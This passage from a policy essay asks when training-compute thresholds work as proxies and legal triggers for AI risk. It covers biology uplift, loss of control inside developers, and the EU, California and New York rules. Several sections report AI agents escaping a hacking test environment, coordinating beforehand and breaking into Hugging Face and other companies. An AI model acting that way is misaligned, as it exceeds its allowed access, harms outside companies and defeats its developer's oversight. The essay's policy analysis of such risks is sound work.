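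Biological work of this kind is also a chain of steps. Suppose a project has five stages, and a novice has a 50% chance of completing each of the first four and a 5% chance of completing the fifth, which depends on practical skill. The overall chance of success is about 0.3%. If AI makes the first four stages certain, the overall chance rises to 5% and can't go higher unless the fifth stage becomes easier to complete. The need for practical skill is a weak link that protects the public, but the risk has still grown sixteenfold, which would matter a great deal if a success could kill many people.

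Anterola and colleagues tried to set a numerical danger threshold for biology but concluded that the evidence was too limited. Safeguards also vary between models. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in its comparison. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks.

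Specialised biological models are a separate problem because they learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text and can be powerful even when small. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. The usual rule of thumb puts its training compute at about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a two-hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4, so a rule that applied only to the largest training runs would not cover it.

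Evo 2's developers removed viruses that infect animals and plants from its training data as a precaution, so the model performs poorly on them. A model of the same size trained on different data would carry a different risk. For this type of model, the contents of the training data are a much better warning sign than training FLOP. A user would still need expertise and a laboratory to do anything with the output.

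### Loss of control inside a developer

Developers use their own models first, often months before release. The danger from a system that acts against its developer's wishes during that time does not depend on how quickly hospitals or banks adopt AI. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* mentions that in the summer of 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents left the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

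Training compute gives some idea of what a system could do if it behaved this way, but little idea of whether it will. That depends on how the developer trained it, which accounts and tools it can use, and whether anyone is watching. A weaker model with access to every company server could do more damage than a stronger one in a sealed environment.

Total compute matters more here than in the other cases, because it limits how many copies can run. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^13 FLOP a second to write 100 tokens a second. An H100 working at a tenth of its rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic could run about five copies, so a company with 100,000 H100s could run about half a million. People could not read everything half a million agents write, so other AI systems would do most of the monitoring. Copies that do AI research could also help produce stronger successors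 sooner. For this reason, Anterola and colleagues base their proposed threshold for automated research on an observed jump in the rate of AI progress, not on an estimate of a particular harm.

A dangerous model is also hard to get rid of once it exists, and a limit on training compute works only before then. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. *The Closing Window* argues that a country could delete such a model and still be unable to prove to its rivals that no copy remained.

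### Job loss and concentration of power

Job loss comes closest to the historical pattern. Before cutting a job, an employer has to find that AI can do most of it, reorganise the rest, and accept the risk of mistakes. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. Epoch AI concluded that the models could not yet automate the organisation. Even if they could, job losses may lag far behind capability in most firms, since more than 90% of the executives in the four-country survey had seen no effect on employment.

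The delay between AI becoming able to do a job and replacing the worker can be short where nobody has to reorganise, as when a freelance translator's customers switch to a free chatbot. A forecaster should therefore look at who decides to replace a worker and what else that person would have to change.

Concentration of power also depends on adoption, but sometimes only a few people need to adopt AI. A company gains economic power from AI only if many customers come to rely on it, which takes time and gives rivals a chance to catch up. A government that wanted to replace censors or police analysts with AI would need to change only one agency. Dissent among officials has often restrained governments, and replacing those officials with AI would weaken that restraint. Chip ownership is a better warning sign of this danger than the size of any training run, because an owner can keep using the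 chips and can refuse them to others.

### When is compute a valid proxy for danger?

According to *The Closing Window*, a limit on training compute works only if training an advanced model requires a large cluster that a government can monitor, and if every model below the limit is safe. Compute can be a useful proxy for danger without being that reliable, but it fails for similar reasons.

Training compute is most useful for comparing general-purpose models built at about the same time with similar methods. Among these, the model trained with the most compute is the most likely to have a dangerous ability that nobody has seen before. The comparison becomes less reliable the further apart in time the models were built. It also fails if a developer can add the ability through special data or later training, as happened with GLM-5.3, or if a user can get it by using more compute for inference.

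For growth in compute to increase a danger, the ability it brings must also be what was missing. A would-be hacker may already have a computer, a target and a motive, so a better model can lead directly to more harm. A novice in a laboratory has other problems to solve, and an employer has other decisions to make, so more compute may change very little for them until some slower-growing input increases too.

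Finally, the ability must continue to require a lot of compute to obtain. Releasing a model's weights ends that requirement abruptly, because others can then use the ability without training a model themselves. Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed more gradually. If a hacking ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP and efficiency then triples every year, a developer could reproduce it four years later with about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly half of what Evo 2 used.

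## When does a compute threshold make a good legal trigger?

Several governments have adopted compute thresholds, legal rules that apply to a model once its training compute passes a set number of FLOP. The compute needed to reproduce a dangerous ability falls every year, but a threshold written into statute stays the same until legislators change it. How much this matters depends on what a developer has to do after crossing the threshold.

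### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. These duties began to apply in August 2025. The Commission can correct for models that the threshold misclassifies. A developer can argue that its model poses less risk than its compute suggests, though the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of the model's abilities or number of users.

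President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10^26 training operations. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), developers of models above it had to notify the government, describe how they protected the model's weights, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2, the DNA model trained with about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, would have been well above the lower threshold but far below the general one. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

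California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026 and also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The count includes compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to the model, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A developer that exceeds only the compute threshold must publish a fairly general transparency report. One that also has over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law prescribes no standard for these documents, according to an analysis for the California Assembly (2025). Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent.

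New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from January 2027. The bill the legislature first passed also covered some models distilled from larger ones, but the final version follows California's law more closely. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), Illinois has enacted a broadly similar law.

At the federal level there are only proposals. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a federal AI safety law, and a threshold of 10^25 FLOP is under discussion. In August the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models, but it decided not to publish the framework.

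| Rule | Line (FLOP) | Status in December 2026 | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
| Biden's executive order | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological sequence models | Revoked | Notification, security details and test results |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | In force | Transparency and incident reports, plus a risk framework for large companies |
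| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same as in California |
| Federal proposal | 10^25 | Under discussion | Safety rules, not yet settled |

None of these rules bans a model just for passing the number.

### The case for starting with compute

Heim and Koessler, writing from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, defended compute thresholds even though they consider compute a crude proxy for a model's capabilities and an even cruder one for its risks. A regulator has to choose which models to examine, and compute is available when better measures are not. A developer can estimate the FLOP before training starts, and a company that rents out the chips can confirm the figure without learning the model's design. Because large runs are expensive, the threshold also exempts most small firms.

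Heim and Koessler would therefore use compute as an initial filter. A developer whose model crossed the threshold would have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results would largely determine which safeguards the model needs. They would let regulators require some precautions based on compute alone, as long as those precautions can be lifted if the tests show little danger.

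The same two-stage rule appears in Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier and stricter bill in 2024. Newsom had asked whether the law should be based on a model's actual risks instead of its compute. The article argues that somebody would then have to assess every model's risks, which start-ups would find hardest to afford. Suppose developers release 2,000 models a year, 20 of them above the compute threshold, and a thorough test for dangerous abilities costs $500,000. Testing all 2,000 would cost $1 billion, compared with $10 million for only the 20 above the threshold. The threshold is clearly worth having if the other 1,980 models are harmless.

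That condition looked safer in 2024, when Transformer could point out that the leading language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. Since then, some Claude models have advanced the frontier with less compute than some older models probably used. Transformer had anticipated something like this, and suggested also covering models that cost a lot to train or had capabilities similar to those of models above the threshold. It admitted that the capability clause was a fudge, since nobody can be sure a model qualifies without testing it.

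### What the count misses

Sara Hooker made the best-known case against thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), which called them shortsighted as then designed. Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that small models often outperform larger ones. Heim and Koessler reply that this misjudges the purpose of thresholds, which the laws use mostly to trigger scrutiny. Their reply addresses the concern about harmless large models, which would only undergo an unnecessary test, but dangerous small models would still go untested.

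Newer training methods have made the second kind of mistake more likely. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (2025), a collaboration with writers from Google DeepMind, notes that pretraining accounted for 90 to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its law. A FLOP spent on training a model to reason can now add much more capability than a FLOP of pretraining. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on a graduate-level science test, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, which was probably its base model. The extra training probably used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining, so a regulator tracking total training compute would have seen little change.

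Developers also use a lot of compute that the legal count may leave out. DistilBERT, an early model trained to imitate a larger "teacher" model, kept 97% of the teacher's performance with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. Laws usually don't count the teacher's training compute toward the smaller model's total. Generating artificial training text for Microsoft's phi-4 took compute equal to about a quarter of its pretraining budget. The EU counts such compute, but Biden's order did not. Neither counts the compute used to train the separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning. No count of training compute includes the tools and inference budget that a user adds later.

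Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute. This was a sensible simplification in 2024, because fine-tuning typically took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and never more than about 14% in the large cases they knew of. But Epoch AI found that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months. At that rate, a stage that starts at 1% of pretraining compute would match it in six to ten months. California's rule has therefore held up better, because it counts more than pretraining.

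In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos identify several ordinary techniques that preserve or raise a model's capability while lowering the compute that a law would count. Lawmakers can close some of the resulting gaps in coverage by defining training compute more carefully. But a longer definition makes the threshold harder to apply before training begins, and being able to apply it that early was one of the main attractions of using compute. Epoch AI adds that a regulator who counted all of the compute would still not know how much weight to give each kind.

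### How a fixed line ages

If a capability first takes C FLOP to produce and efficiency grows g-fold a year, a developer can reproduce it t years later with C / g^t FLOP. The table starts with a capability that first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP.

| Years later | FLOP needed if efficiency triples each year | FLOP needed if it grows sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
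| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

The compute needed for the capability falls below California's threshold almost immediately, and below the EU's after about two years in one case and 15 months in the other. Something similar has already happened with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which can complete much longer software tasks than GPT-4 could but, by outside estimates, took less than a quarter of the training compute. The EU's presumption would apply to GPT-4 but not to gpt-oss-120b, unless the Commission designated the newer model separately.

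A fixed threshold also covers more models over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will have passed 10^26. A regulator that could examine 20 models a year in depth would need about 5 to 15 years to examine the first group. These forecasts may be too high, since outsiders seem to have overestimated how much compute some developers use. Even so, a regulator could have far too many models to examine and still miss a dangerous one below the threshold.

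LawAI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) support compute thresholds as a way to keep rules narrow, but warn that exact numbers are particularly likely to become obsolete. It isn't obvious whether to raise or lower them over time, but a regulator looking for abilities that no model has had before should raise them to keep up with the largest models. Kumar and Manning considered a rule for every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, which would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year. But one developer's enormous run would raise the threshold for everyone, and could exempt a rival that trained a better model with less compute.

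A compute threshold meant to track abilities already known to be dangerous should fall as efficiency improves. A legislature would then have to decide how fast. After three years, a threshold based on sixfold annual gains would be one-eighth of one based on threefold gains, and researchers still disagree about which rate is closer to the truth. A falling threshold would also cover companies with much smaller budgets each year.

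California has at least provided for a review, in which its Department of Technology must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple that is to work out, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to the state's entry for *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. Compute meets all three criteria better than most of the alternatives. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would then have to pass.

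Agreements meant to prevent dangerous training altogether suffer most as a compute threshold ages. Some proposals for an international slowdown assume that inspectors can watch every cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. backslashN calls Anthropic's disclosure really bad news for such plans. One of them, Plan A, would let researchers publish better algorithms on the assumption that only monitored clusters could use them. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 29,000 H100s if it lasts 100 days and the chips achieve 40% of their rated 16-bit speed. If efficiency tripled every year, about 1,100 H100s could produce the same result after three years, and inspectors would find them much harder to locate.

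### The dispute over 10^25

In late 2026 the choice between thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP became a political argument. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic backed 10^25, arguing that a threshold of 10^26 misses capable models. Anthropic's own releases are good evidence that it does. Most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so California's law does not class them as frontier models. One larger run is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer, which must have a general framework, but the law requires transparency reports only for models above the threshold.

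David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had objected to the lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP on 30 November. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued that it would impose costs that rich laboratories could absorb more easily than smaller developers. The article puts leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. If several of the best models used less than 10^26 FLOP, they are at less than ten times the threshold, and it looks much less excessive.

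The burden depends on how small the affected companies are. At 40% of its rated 16-bit speed, an H100 needs about 7 million hours to perform 10^25 FLOP. At $2 an hour, the final training run costs about $14 million, before salaries and failed experiments. A duty costing $500,000 would add about 3.5% to that, but only about 0.35% to a run ten times as large. Sacks is therefore right that the smaller company pays proportionately more, although a company that can spend $14 million on a training run is not tiny. The objection also grows stronger with time. If chips give 50% more computation per dollar each year, the same run will cost about $4 million after three years, and the duty will add 12%.

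Whether a compute threshold makes a good legal trigger depends heavily on how the law treats companies that adapt someone else's model. If a start-up had to count all the compute used to train any open model it fine-tuned, a 10^25 threshold could cover thousands of small firms. The Commission's 2025 guidelines largely avoid this by treating a company that modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A federal law could copy that rule, which would address much of Sacks's objection.

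McCandlish also cites the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company from a supposedly secure internal environment. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the agents had communicated and worked together beforehand. It adds that Anthropic's agents had also reached the internet and hacked into companies from an internal environment. *Out of Bounds* (Mehta, 2026) concludes that the incident exposed deep flaws in both the laboratories' security and AI regulation.

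Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to state officials, the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in California's SB 53. The reason may have had nothing to do with compute. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and there is no report that the break-in hurt anyone. If that was the reason, a lower compute threshold would have made no difference. The incident is stronger evidence for broadening the definition of what developers must report than for lowering the compute threshold to 10^25.

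After the attack, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In November Newsom's office published recommendations that go well beyond reporting. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists independent testing during training, development and deployment, as well as power to order an emergency shutdown and to cap AI systems' work on designing their own successors. These are not law, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly in January, according to *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026). The proposed baseline standards would apply to all AI companies. Without some filter, that could burden small developers far more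 than the threshold Sacks objects to.

### What else could trigger scrutiny?

Capability tests come closest to measuring what lawmakers want to know, but the results depend on how hard the tester tries. A bigger inference budget more than tripled the length of the hacking tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex could complete. A developer hoping to stay under a capability limit would have little reason to pay for that budget, so an independent tester should set it. Tests also come too late for some rules. OpenAI's agents broke out during a test of their hacking ability, so the rules for containing a model have to apply before anyone knows what it can do. Compute is a useful trigger for those rules because the developer knows the amount in advance.

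OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed basing common limits on pretraining loss. A developer can't get under a loss limit by training more efficiently, which is an advantage over a FLOP limit. If a new method reaches the same loss with a tenth of the compute, the model still counts as equally advanced. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic values loss as a research tool but objects to using it as the limit, because it leaves out what models learn through reinforcement learning. For example, no loss limit could have allowed GPT-4o and stopped the much stronger o3, since their losses were almost the same.

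Companies also measure loss on different text and in different units. A law would need a common test set that every developer could use and none could train on. Even then, a developer close to the limit could train the base model to a slightly worse loss and make up the difference later. Loss would be more useful to a regulator as one of several warning signs, especially if it began to fall much faster than before.

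Regulators could also base the trigger on the company instead of the model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan suggested a trigger such as a company's annual spending on AI research and development. That spending includes failed experiments, teacher models and synthetic training data, which a count of the final model's training compute can miss. A company-level trigger can also address dangers that arise inside a laboratory before release. But a large technology company could exceed the threshold while building only harmless systems, and a small one could produce a dangerous model by adapting a rival's open weights. A revenue trigger, which California uses for its stricter tier, can also miss a well-funded laboratory that has no product to sell.

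Larsen and Dean would have companies disclose how they use all their compute. Each company would log the chips, hours and purpose of each workload, and separate research that makes models more capable from customer service, safety research and other uses. An independent auditor would check the records. Larsen and Dean think a company determined to cheat could get around the basic version, but they estimate in the full proposal that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a company that reports using 15% of its compute for capabilities research might really be using 21%.

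Larsen and Dean would also cap the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research at 15%. They estimate that starting in January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI research by about a year. The delay may be this short because compute grows quickly. In their example, capabilities research takes 64% of a company's compute without a cap, so the cap would cut it to less than a quarter of that amount. But OpenAI's stock of compute recently grew about fourfold a year, and at that rate, 15% of the new stock would equal 64% of the old one after about a year. Larsen and Dean consider the delay too short to be enough, and would use it to prepare stricter rules. Disclosure without the cap would still be valuable, because outsiders need the figure for research compute more than any other, and companies don't publish it.

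### Does slow adoption leave time to wait?

Rules written before people use a technology widely may regulate the wrong thing. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe deciding when to regulate as an evidence dilemma, in which acting too early can entrench ineffective policies and acting too late can leave society exposed. Slow adoption seems to favour waiting. If hospitals take ten years to let AI make diagnoses, legislators can see how the first hospitals manage before writing detailed rules for the rest.

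For harms of this kind, slow adoption does give lawmakers time to respond, and training compute is a poor trigger anyway. A small model that wrongly rejects insurance claims can hurt more people than a huge one that few people use. Lawmakers can instead regulate hospitals, insurers and employers according to what they do with the model. Many of these industries already have a regulator.

Slow adoption gives no such extra time against hackers or a laboratory's own runaway agents. It can make matters worse when the slow adopters are the people who should be installing security fixes. Open-weight models have recently taken about half a year to match the best closed models at hacking, much less time than a legislature usually needs to act. The EU's negotiators agreed on the 10^25 threshold in December 2023, and the duties began 20 months later. Over that period, threefold annual efficiency gains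 would cut the compute needed for a given capability about 6-fold, and sixfold gains would cut it about 20-fold.

Early rules are easiest to defend when they mainly gather information and legislators can readily change them. Singer and colleagues see SB 53 as this kind of rule, under which companies describe their precautions, the state checks what they say, and the evidence helps lawmakers decide what to require next. Reason Foundation supports the law for similar reasons in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, although it thinks the definition of a frontier model needs improvement. If the reports contain nothing alarming, the state has lost little by asking for them. Waiting for proof of widespread harm would do far more damage if the first clear case were a successful attack on a power grid.

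### When the number should stop mattering

Whether a compute threshold makes a good legal trigger depends partly on what happens when it misclassifies a model. Suppose 200 models exceed the threshold, 10 of which are dangerous, and another 5 dangerous models fall below it. If exceeding the threshold triggers a $500,000 test, developers spend $95 million testing harmless models, and regulators have a good chance of finding the 10 dangerous ones. That may be a reasonable price for preventing a catastrophe. If exceeding it triggers a ban, the public loses 190 harmless models, and the 5 dangerous models below the threshold remain legal.

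A compute threshold is therefore a good trigger for a duty that costs little compared with the training run, has to start before the model can be tested, and ends or changes when better evidence arrives. Notifying the regulator, securing the weights and preparing a sealed test environment all meet these conditions. Refusing permission to release a model does not, because by then the regulator can use test results.

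Falling below the compute threshold should not be treated as proof that a model is safe either. A regulator needs the power to examine a smaller model after a serious incident, an unexpected test result or a large jump in ability. GLM-5.3, for example, became far better than its predecessor at exploiting software flaws without a new base model. A sensible law would require its developer to test it again before publishing the weights, even if the extra training had barely changed the FLOP count.
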